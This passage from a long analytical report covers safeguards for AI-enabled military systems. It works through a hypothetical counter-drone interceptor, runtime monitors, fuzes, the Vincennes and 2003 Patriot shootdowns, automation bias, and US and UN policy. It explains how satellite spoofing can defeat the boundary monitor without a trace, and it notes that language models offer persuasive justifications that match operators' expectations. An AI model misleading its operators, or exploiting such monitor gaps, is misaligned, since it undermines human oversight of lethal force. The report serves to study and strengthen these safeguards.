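It also gives no distances or durations. Suppose the airfield's commander orders the interceptors to stay within a 4-by-4-kilometre square, and the order expires at 03:00. Because the clause refers to completing engagements, an interceptor that needs 12 seconds for its final approach must begin it by 02:59:48. If it misses that cutoff and has lost its radio link, the operator cannot give it more time, so it has to break off.

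The clause may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the memorandum also calls for fielded systems to be robust, steerable and controllable. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would reduce the risks of a revision that compresses testing or curtails human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by December.

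### What the machine must measure

Each limit relies on a different measurement, and some are much easier to make than others.

| Constraint | Example for the interceptor | What the drone must sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No engagement after 03:00 | Time since take-off | Someone enters the wrong time |
| Number | No more than six engagements a night | Its own firing, and that of the other drones | Drones without a link cannot share a count |
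| Place | Stay inside the square | Its position, speed and heading | False or missing navigation signals |
| Loss of link | Return after five seconds without contact | Coded messages from the ground | Jamming |
| Target type | Attack drones only | What the object is | The classifier's errors |

Time limits are the easiest constraint to enforce. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 0.14 seconds in a two-hour flight, and even the Patriot's error of 0.34 seconds at Dhahran would hardly matter for an order that expires at 03:00. The crew should set the clock on the ground, and the drone should then ignore time signals from navigation satellites, because an enemy who fakes those signals could falsify the time as well as the position.

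Counting engagements is trivial for a single drone that destroys itself when it fires, but harder for a group. If 20 interceptors take off and the order allows six engagements, drones without a radio link cannot track how many others have already fired. The crew can solve this by arming only six before take-off.

The drone detects a lost link by measuring the time since the last valid message. At 50 metres per second, it flies 250 metres during a five-second gap. The messages need a secret code so that an enemy cannot imitate the ground station. Engineers have to decide what the drone does after losing the link, because returning, landing and self-destruction each endanger different people.

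Target type is the exception, because the drone identifies it with the same classifier whose errors the constraint is supposed to contain. Engineers can partly avoid this circularity by replacing the category with a measurable property, such as allowing the warhead to fire only at objects with a wingspan below 4 metres. The drone would estimate wingspan by multiplying an object's angular width in the image by its distance, as measured by a laser rangefinder. At 1,000 metres, a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan spans 0.01 radians, and a drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan spans 0.0025 radians.

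This rule would have stopped the interceptor from firing at the light aircraft seen against the low sun. However, wingspan is only a proxy for whether someone is on board. A helicopter seen head-on with its rotor blurred might measure less than 4 metres, in which case the rule would not protect it. The rule would also stop the interceptor from firing at large attack drones, such as the converted light aircraft that Ukraine has flown against targets in Russia.

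### The Simplex architecture

To enforce a boundary, the program has to measure the drone's position and act while the drone still has room to turn, because a drone that reacts only when it reaches the line will cross it. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex component before the component breaks a safety limit.

Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. It has three parts:

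- A complex controller does the work well, but nobody can verify it fully. In the interceptor, this is the learned software that chases targets.
- A backup controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify. The interceptor's backup only has to make a steep turn away from the boundary.
- A decision module checks the drone's state several times a second and passes control to the backup when necessary.

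The decision module checks whether the backup could still keep the drone safe if the complex controller did the worst possible thing until the next check. As long as it could, the complex controller may continue. The safety argument therefore needs no assumption about the learned software, so engineers don't have to repeat it each time the developers retrain the network.

Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747.

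ASTM F3269 turns the idea into an engineering practice. The standards organisation ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to aircraft systems generally. It combines a complex function that developers cannot assure by conventional means with a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch, and it covers how to manage the monitor's inputs. The monitor, switch and recovery functions need a high level of assurance, but the complex function can have less. The UK's Military Aviation Authority likewise advises developers to bound AI with conventional monitors.

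The backup has to be safe with respect to every hazard. A sharp turn away from the boundary, for example, could take the interceptor into the path of an arriving transport aircraft. If there are several monitors, engineers must decide which takes priority, and their proof has to cover cases where two monitors command opposite turns.

### The interceptor at its boundary

Suppose the interceptor flies straight at the boundary at a speed *v* of 50 metres per second. Its backup turns with a bank angle *φ* of 45 degrees, the monitor checks the position every *τ* = 0.2 seconds, and the measured position can be wrong by up to *e* = 30 metres. An aircraft in a level turn follows a circle of radius *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. After a quarter of that circle, the drone flies parallel to the line. The monitor must therefore act at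 a distance of

*d* = *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*) + *vτ* + *e* = 255 + 10 + 30 = 295 metres

The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| None | 295 m |
| The drone approaches at 30 degrees to the line instead of head-on | 69 m |
| The drone takes an extra second to begin its turn | 345 m |
| A wind of 10 metres per second blows towards the line | 382 m |
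| The drone flies at 100 metres per second | 1,070 m |

Doubling the drone's speed makes its turning circle four times as large. The wind also carries the drone outwards throughout the turn, so a monitor verified only for still air could fail in wind.

The 295-metre margin around the inside of the 4-kilometre square also covers 27 per cent of its area, although the drone can still fly there when it isn't heading outwards. The drone could not fly even a circle at this speed and bank in an area less than about 570 metres across without risking a violation, so the planning software should reject such an area before take-off.

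### Barrier functions

The Simplex monitor leaves the learned controller alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function achieves the same limit with smaller corrections. Engineers define a quantity *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the drone, so that *h* is zero or more whenever the drone is safe. They then allow only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

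Here *α* is an increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero. The condition limits how fast the safety margin *h* may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. When *h* reaches zero, it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. At each step, a short program picks the permitted command closest to the learned controller's command.

For the interceptor, *h* can be the distance left over after subtracting the position error and the room needed to turn:

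*h* = *d* − 30 − 255(1 − sin *θ*)

The angle *θ* is 0 when the drone heads straight out and 90 degrees when it flies along the boundary. Let *α*(*h*) be 0.5*h*, with *h* in metres and time in seconds. A drone heading straight out at 50 metres per second may continue until *h* is 100, which happens 385 metres from the line. At 335 metres, *h* is 50 and may shrink by at most 25 metres per second, so the program demands a turn of about 5.6 degrees per second. A bank of about 27 degrees is enough for this. The full 45-degree bank becomes necessary only when *h* reaches zero. (The proof assumes continuous control. With a check every 0.2 seconds, the drone needs the additional 10 metres from the earlier calculation.)

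The guarantee depends on choosing an *h* for which the drone always has a permitted command. The *h* in this example meets this condition because a 45-degree turn keeps it constant. The more obvious choice, *h* = *d*, would not work. At 60 metres from the line it would limit the outward speed to 30 metres per second, but a drone arriving at 50 metres per second cannot turn fast enough to comply. The program would then have no permitted command, and the drone would cross the line even though the inequality was correct.

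### Fuzes

Weapon designers have long relied on simple devices that prevent an explosion until certain physical conditions hold. The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, and its NATO counterpart, STANAG 4187, require at least two independent safety features, each of which can prevent accidental arming and must be released by a different physical condition. In an artillery shell, for instance, the acceleration of firing can release one feature and the shell's spin the other. A shell dropped from a truck is jolted but doesn't spin, so it stays unarmed. The fuze also delays arming until the shell is far enough from the gun crew.

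MIL-STD-1316 also requires that the safety system fail no more than once in a million before the intended arming sequence begins. Two locks that fail independently can meet this limit if each fails at most once in 1,000, and about 3,000 failure-free trials of each are enough to show that. Independence was doubtful for the interceptor's classifier and interlocks, but it is easier to defend for a fuze because acceleration and spin act on separate mechanisms. Engineers still have to look for causes that could make both locks fail, such as corrosion or an assembly error.

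An enemy also cannot use radio to fake the launch acceleration that a fuze senses. The fuze protects the people who store, carry and launch the weapon, but it does not identify the target, so once armed it works equally well against a drone or an airliner.

The interceptor could extend the principle by powering its firing circuit only while the monitor confirms that the drone is inside its area and its order has not lapsed. If the drone left the area because of a broken rudder, it could still fall on somebody, but its warhead would not explode.

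### Auto GCAS and the X-62A

The most convincing flight evidence for runtime assurance comes from an aircraft with a human pilot. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continually compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last safe moment, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a trainee passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system began to pull his F-16 out of the dive. The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots.

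The pilot here plays the role of the complex controller, which nobody can verify and which occasionally stops working. Auto GCAS doesn't need information about why the aircraft is diving. Its designers prioritized not obstructing the pilot over preventing every collision, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with low flying.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of dives in which the system should have acted and did not, as well as the number of rescues. The ground is also easier to guard against than crewed aircraft near the interceptor, because it stays in place and engineers can map it in advance. The aircraft move, and some may not appear on any sensor.

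The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, has flown with learned controllers. It made 21 test flights for a DARPA programme between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with close-range manoeuvres against a crewed F-16. Developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during this period. They could do so because the rest of the aircraft enforced limits on the learned controllers and two human safety pilots were on board. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

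The trials showed that a team can fly and rapidly update learned controllers within a protective envelope. They provide little evidence about rare failures, because 21 flights without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 13 per cent per flight. The aircraft did not fire live weapons, so the trials did not show how such an envelope would handle a wrongly identified target.

### A wrong target inside the limits

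Limits on place and time address two of the interceptor's three main hazards, but they do not correct a wrong identification. If an air ambulance crosses the square at 02:30 and the classifier labels it an attack drone, the interceptor destroys it and people die. This is the mishap the programme most wanted to prevent, and it can happen when every monitor works and the interceptor is in the right place, at a permitted time, on its first engagement.

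Supporters of constraints can argue that limits cap the harm even when the AI component is wrong. If a crew arms six interceptors for the night, there can be at most six wrong engagements, even if an enemy has found a way to make the classifier err on every image. This cap doesn't depend on the classifier's error rate, so it holds even though there is no stable error rate to measure under attack.

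Limits also reduce the number of people exposed. Suppose a crewed aircraft enters the square unannounced once in 1,000 night hours, so the chance of this happening during a one-hour order is about 1 in 1,000. If the classifier is always wrong and the interlocks fail in 1 encounter in 10,000, a wrong engagement occurs on about 1 in 10 million nights with such an order. Even with no trust in the classifier, this rate is lower than the original budget of 1 in 1,000,000, although the budget is per encounter and this rate is per night.

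The weak point is the assumption that the aircraft's arrival is independent of the attack, since air ambulances come because people have been hurt. If one arrives unannounced on 1 attack night in 20, the chance of a wrong engagement rises to 1 in 200,000 per attack night. The reply is therefore strongest where the commander can keep crewed aircraft away, such as over a closed military range or an empty stretch of sea, and weakest over a busy airfield or a town.

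### False positions and missed attacks

If an enemy transmits false satellite signals that shift the interceptor's measured position by 300 metres, the interceptor can cross the real line by up to 270 metres, because the margin allowed for only 30. The monitor would not detect the crossing, so it would not intervene, and its log would record no violation.

Engineers can compare the drone's satellite-navigation position with an estimate from its accelerometers, but that estimate deteriorates quickly. A constant accelerometer error of one-thousandth of gravity produces a position error of 30 metres after 78 seconds and about 440 metres after five minutes. An enemy who shifts the satellite-navigation position by half a metre per second would move it 300 metres in ten minutes. By then the accelerometer estimate could be wrong by nearly 1.8 kilometres, so the comparison would not reveal the deception.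 The drone could also match camera images of the ground against a map, but this might add another learned component to a monitor valued mainly for its simplicity.

Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to design weapons with AI so that they withstand spoofing. Under this rule, the navigation receiver needs as much attention as the classifier, because every guarantee about the boundary depends on the receiver. Programmes may concentrate on the classifier instead.

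If the drone detects that its position is unreliable, it has to stop, and an enemy can exploit that too. By triggering the loss-of-link rule, a jammer can send every interceptor home without deceiving any of them. An enemy who watches the interceptors turn back can work out where the boundary is and keep attack drones just beyond it. The enemy can also wait until 03:01, when the order has lapsed and the airfield is undefended.

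A constraint forces the commander to choose in advance between two kinds of failure, and no calculation about the monitor can determine which rule is better. An interceptor over a city might reasonably return to base when it loses its link. Over an isolated air base under mass attack, the commander might prefer it to continue for two more minutes inside a small area free of civilian traffic.

### Limits that people move

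After several nights of attacks from just outside the square, the commander will probably want a bigger square. If he or she widens it from 4 by 4 to 10 by 10 kilometres and extends the order from one hour to eight, the area grows by a factor of 6.25 and the time by 8. If stray aircraft are evenly spread, the interceptors will meet 50 times as many. The monitor will enforce the new limits as reliably as the old ones, and the proof of its software will still be valid, but the safety case for the mission will no longer hold.

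Military policy adds to this pressure. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary signed a memorandum to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. It directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, but leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A revised US targeting doctrine seen by Bloomberg states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries that report, along with a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Neither document directs commanders to widen a boundary, but both make a narrow one harder to defend against the argument that it causes delay.

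Developers can at least make such changes visible. They could set an outer limit that the unit in the field cannot alter, and let the commander choose any area within it. Changes within that limit could require two people and expire after one night. These measures would protect against a tired officer who enters the wrong number, but not against a chain of command that wants the larger area and has the authority to order it.

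### The same limits in the UN talks

Diplomats have arrived at almost the same list of constraints by starting from the law. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an active autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, where or when it will strike. The law of armed conflict still requires people to spare civilians and take precautions in attack.

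In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also called for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

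A UN group of governmental experts has since drafted possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980 that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The chair introduced a working draft in 2024, as a United Nations transcript records. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It then says that states should take several measures, including these:

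- limiting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

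A runtime monitor could enforce most of this list, but the restriction to military objects again depends on recognition. The monitor's limits are stored in a file that the learned software cannot write to, and the monitor can cut power to the warhead when the order expires, even without a radio link. The prohibition also has separate tests for limiting a weapon's effects and for anticipating them. The airfield's commander can limit the interceptor's effects by keeping the area small and the order short, but anticipating them requires some knowledge of who might be in that area and what the classifier would do.

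The experts revised the draft several more times in 2026, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). They finished on the night of 4 September, when the treaty's 128 member states agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use, as Italy's disarmament mission (2026) reported. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had welcomed the elements in the preceding draft as reflecting common ground. But the ICRC (2026) also wanted to ban weapons that target people directly and to limit targets to "military objectives by nature". An attack drone is military by nature, whereas a civilian lorry can become a military objective through its use, which a camera may be unable to show.

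States also disagree about what the text commits them to. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, parameters that a human authorised before the mission can provide much of the human control, so it matters more that the weapon can stay within them.

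The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. At the conference, about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Until at least 2028, therefore, national policy, existing law and the commander at the airfield will still determine the size of the interceptor's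 square and the hour at which its order lapses.

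## When does a human operator count as a safeguard?

No monitor on the interceptor can recognise a wrong target, so the programme will probably list the officer who approves each plan as a further layer of protection. Chemical engineers add up a plant's safeguards using layer of protection analysis, in which a layer counts only if it can stop the accident by itself and works independently of the part whose failure it should catch. They apply this test to operators who respond to alarms as well as to relief valves.

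### Information, time, training and the power to stop

An officer who sees only the assistant's draft has nothing to check it against. A plan that expires at 05:00 looks as sensible as one that expires at 03:00, and the officer can tell which is right only if the standing order is displayed separately.

The officer also needs time. An attack drone that flies at 50 metres per second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in five minutes. If the interceptor takes two minutes to reach it, the officer has at most three minutes to read the draft, look up the order and decide, and less time if several drafts arrive together.

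Training has to cover the assistant's typical mistakes, and the officer must have practised rejecting drafts as well as approving them. A rejection must also prevent the launch. If a draft takes effect unless somebody objects within 30 seconds, it can go through without review because the officer is on the telephone.

Plant engineers commonly assume that an operator who meets all these conditions still fails 1 time in 10. That is the highest rate in the range for human error in the Air Force's rules for the Arnold complex.

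### How dependence changes the failure rate

The rate at which wrong plans get through is

*P*(wrong plan approved) = *P*(assistant errs) × *P*(officer approves, given that the assistant erred)

Suppose the assistant makes an error in 1 draft in 100, and the officer, working alone, would miss 1 error in 10. If the officer's judgement is independent of the draft, an error will get past both in 1 draft in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1). But if the officer accepts 90 per cent of wrong drafts because they come from the assistant, the rate is 9 in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.9), and the officer's review has reduced the risk by 10 per cent instead of the 90 per cent the programme claimed.

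Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human error for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives formulas for the cases in between. The formulas were meant for one person's action following another's, such as a technician checking a colleague's work, so they are only a rough guide for a person checking a machine. *N* is the chance that the checker would miss the error when working independently.

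| Dependence | Chance of missing the error | With *N* = 0.1 | Wrong plans approved per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Under high dependence, improving the officer's skill hardly helps. Lowering *N* from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces wrong plans from 5.5 to about 5.1 per 1,000, whereas removing the dependence would reduce them to 1 per 1,000 even with *N* still at 0.1.

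The programme can measure how often officers miss errors instead of assuming a figure. Testers would plant faulty drafts in the officers' normal work and intercept any that an officer approved. An officer would have to catch 29 in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate of at most 1 in 10. A realistic test is slow because the planted errors must be rare, as people look harder when they expect a mistake every few minutes. At ten drafts a night and one planted error per 100 drafts, the test would take 290 nights.

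### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and controlled missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with the crew's recollections and found that the recordings were right.

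The crew made two mistakes in reading the data. The first involved the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area in which the equipment listened for replies stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. During that time he picked up a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. From then on, key members of the crew believed they were tracking an F-14.

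In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although Aegis showed it climbing throughout. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the readout on his own console. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the inquiry could not establish whether they had done so independently. Four people who hear the same shouted report over the same circuit may provide only one check.

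Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit an expected story. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that was unlikely because an unidentified aircraft was approaching during a battle and not answering warnings.

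The inquiry recommended redesigning the large shared displays so they could show altitude, which was visible only on individual consoles. It also asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft, to study how stress affects such crews, and to include simulated airliners among the targets in their training. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also expected psychological testing of Aegis operators.

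The earlier formula for the joint rate leaves out such cases, because it assumes that a person can only remove errors. A fuller version is

*P*(wrong engagement) = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *s* is the system's error rate, *a* is the chance that the operator accepts an error, and *b* is the chance that the operator turns a correct output into a wrong engagement. With *s* = 0.01, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.002, the total is about 3 in 1,000, and two-thirds of it comes from the operator. The airfield can keep *b* at zero by letting the officer reject drafts but not order engagements the assistant did not propose. Under this rule, though, an officer who wrongly rejects a good draft leaves the airfield undefended.

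### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft returning from missions, killing all three men aboard. The first was a British Tornado with a crew of two. The other was a US Navy fighter flown by Nathan White, who was on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The programmed criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query, probably because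 its equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct data link to headquarters and could not see the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained, while FlightGlobal calls them newly trained. Both may be true, but the content of their training probably mattered more than how recent it was. It taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

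The British inquiry's published recommendations mostly concern matters under British control, such as research into the Tornado's IFF failures and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and recommended repairing the encrypted IFF mode, sharing more information between air-defence systems, and giving operators more oversight and control.

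The board's figures show why trusting the software was a poor rule. Patriot crews fired at only eleven objects, nine enemy ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which means there was about one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 sorties. Friendly aircraft were so common and enemy missiles so rare that even this very low error rate produced a large share of false targets. Crew members who knew only the error rate per sortie would reasonably trust the label on the screen, but knowing how many of the targets were friendly would lead them to look for confirmation.

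More operator control would have helped the Tornado only if the operators had also had something to confirm the label with.

| Condition | USS Vincennes | Patriot battery that hit the Tornado | Officer at the airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Correct altitude on the consoles, but senior officers relied on spoken reports | Almost none | Standing order and airfield radar on a separate screen |
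| Time | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | About one minute | Up to three minutes |
| Training | Adequate, according to the inquiry, which still wanted practice with simulated airliners | Generic threats, and trust in the system | Practice with faulty drafts |
| Power to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nothing launches without approval |

Both crews could have held their fire, and that power to stop is what people usually mean by "a human in the loop". John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017) that the "human aspects of automation are often the most difficult to resolve".

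### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice with too little checking. Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published experiments on it in 2024. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then said from memory which kind one of them was and whether to fire on it. A robot then gave an assessment, which was in fact random. When it differed from theirs, participants reversed their answers in roughly six cases out of ten.

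If the airfield officer behaved in the same way, the independent check would lose most of its value. Working alone, the officer misses 1 error in 10. Suppose the officer notices the other nine but gives way in 60 per cent of those cases. The officer would then have a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 chance of approving a wrong draft, and would let through 6.4 wrong plans per 1,000 drafts. Asking the officer to form an opinion before seeing the draft would not be enough, because Holbrook's participants did that and still gave way.

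The participants were students and people recruited online, the pictures were hard to remember, and nobody's life depended on the answers. A trained officer with the standing order at hand should do better, but the experiment didn't measure how much better. Experience with the technology also seems to matter. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust an algorithm more without making them better at checking it. These participants were also members of the public, so the result is only suggestive for armed forces.

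A language model's errors can be harder for an operator to catch because the model can also generate arguments for its advice. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that models invent justifications that match users' expectations rather than the process that produced the answer, and that these make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. If the assistant's errors tend to match what the officer already expects, the officer's errors become more dependent on the assistant's, moving towards "complete" dependence in Swain and Guttmann's table. An enemy can try to cause the same effect by planting text in a captured report.

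Workload can also lead staff to check less. In 2022 a US Army corps did targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in 2003. It used Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025 and that every American combatant command had licences by early 2026. Much of the saving comes from using software to collect and pass on data, which people did slowly and with many errors. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may also stop checking information because they assume the software has already checked it.

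If a conventional program checks each draft's times and coordinates, the officer can spend the three minutes on questions that a program can't answer, such as whether the airfield expects an air ambulance.

### Conditions on scope, data and training

Probasco and colleagues ask commanders to check three things before relying on a decision-support system. The first is scope, meaning the tasks and conditions for which the system has been tested. A tool that calculates what a sniper can see from a given point has a clear scope, but a chatbot that identifies units, analyses intelligence, proposes attacks and sends commands to a drone does not. The chatbot's conversational manner also encourages people to use it for untested tasks. The entry form that protects the airfield's assistant from differences in wording would also help keep the assistant within its scope.

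The data must also support the conclusions. Missile trajectories follow physical laws, and engineers have measured many of them. An enemy's next move is harder to predict because it follows no such laws, examples are few, and the enemy conceals or fakes some of them. Probasco and colleagues therefore want extra scrutiny of systems that predict human behaviour. They also suggest describing past evidence instead of announcing a forecast. An officer who is told "There is a 90 per cent chance of an attack from the east" may simply accept it. If the officer is told instead that an attack from the east followed in 9 of 10 earlier cases with the same radar pattern, he or she can question whether the current situation resembles those cases.

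The four researchers' remaining concern is how people and the system work together, and most of their recommendations address it. They recommend that operators train in the classroom and in practice, and that those whose systems support lethal decisions also take examinations. Commanders should certify whole units repeatedly, because both the software and its surroundings change. Each unit should have an AI safety officer who records errors and harm. Three of the four researchers work at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, whose later brief *AI for Military Decision Making* keeps these proposals but calls the safety officer a "Responsible AI Officer".

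Probasco and colleagues also want commanders to decide when and where a unit may use a system, and to withdraw permission when conditions change. A commander can just as easily relax such limits. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that the Israeli military used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. Certifiers would notice such a change only if they examined how the unit works under pressure as well as how its operators perform in a test.

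### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it covers the interceptor. It does not cover software that proposes targets to a person, such as the assistant, even if the person approves nearly every proposal. MIL-STD-882E similarly allows a lower level of rigour for software that only provides information.

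In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue for updating the directive. They say the exclusion rests on the false presumption that a system preserves human judgement as long as it does not carry out the attack itself. In their view, such systems determine which options a commander sees and produce recommendations faster than people can verify them. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI recommendations, require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and keep readable records of the system's reasoning. They also want lawyers to review these systems as a "means or method of warfare", the category that triggers legal review of new weapons.

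Opponents can reply that the law already covers the decision, whatever tools a commander uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for subordinates' violations that they should have prevented. On this view, an officer who signs whatever the assistant drafts is already breaking the rules, and a special rule for software makes no more sense than one for maps or binoculars. Such a rule could also be hard to limit to attack decisions, since similar tools schedule ammunition deliveries. It might also delay systems that reduce civilian harm, a benefit Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider possible if armed forces implement and supervise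 the systems well.

This reply is convincing about who is responsible, but less convincing about whether anyone will catch the error. The law of armed conflict and the captain's responsibility both applied in full aboard the Vincennes, yet the Pentagon found no culpable conduct and disciplined nobody. Crowe reasoned that nobody can double-check every report in battle, so a captain has to rely on his crew. A future inquiry could use the same reasoning to excuse an officer who relied on an officially approved assistant. The duty to do what is feasible also requires less when there is less time, and armed forces want these systems largely because they reduce that time.

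Not all of the institute's proposals would make the officer a better safeguard. Naming an accountable person gives the officer no more information or time. Records of the model's reasoning would help investigators, but showing them to the officer could make a wrong draft more persuasive. Reviewing every target addresses the problem but takes a lot of staff time. If a headquarters handles 1,000 targets a day and spends five minutes reviewing each one at each of four stages, the reviews take 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. A targeting team of 20 would have to handle fewer targets or spend less than five minutes on each review.

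## Who decides that a system may be fielded, and on what argument?

The officer who approves tonight's plan is using a weapon that other people cleared for service months or years earlier. Without having seen tonight's target, they had to judge whether the test reports, proofs, hazard list and training course together justified giving the interceptor to a unit. A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from such evidence to that judgement. British rules require one, whereas American programmes collect much of the same material under MIL-STD-882E but need not combine it into a single argument. Kapusta and colleagues propose something close to a safety case for the Pentagon's AI, built on explicit "assurance claims" that programmes support with evidence and keep up to date after fielding.

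### A safety case for the interceptor

A safety case begins with a top claim and the context in which it holds. The interceptor's might read:

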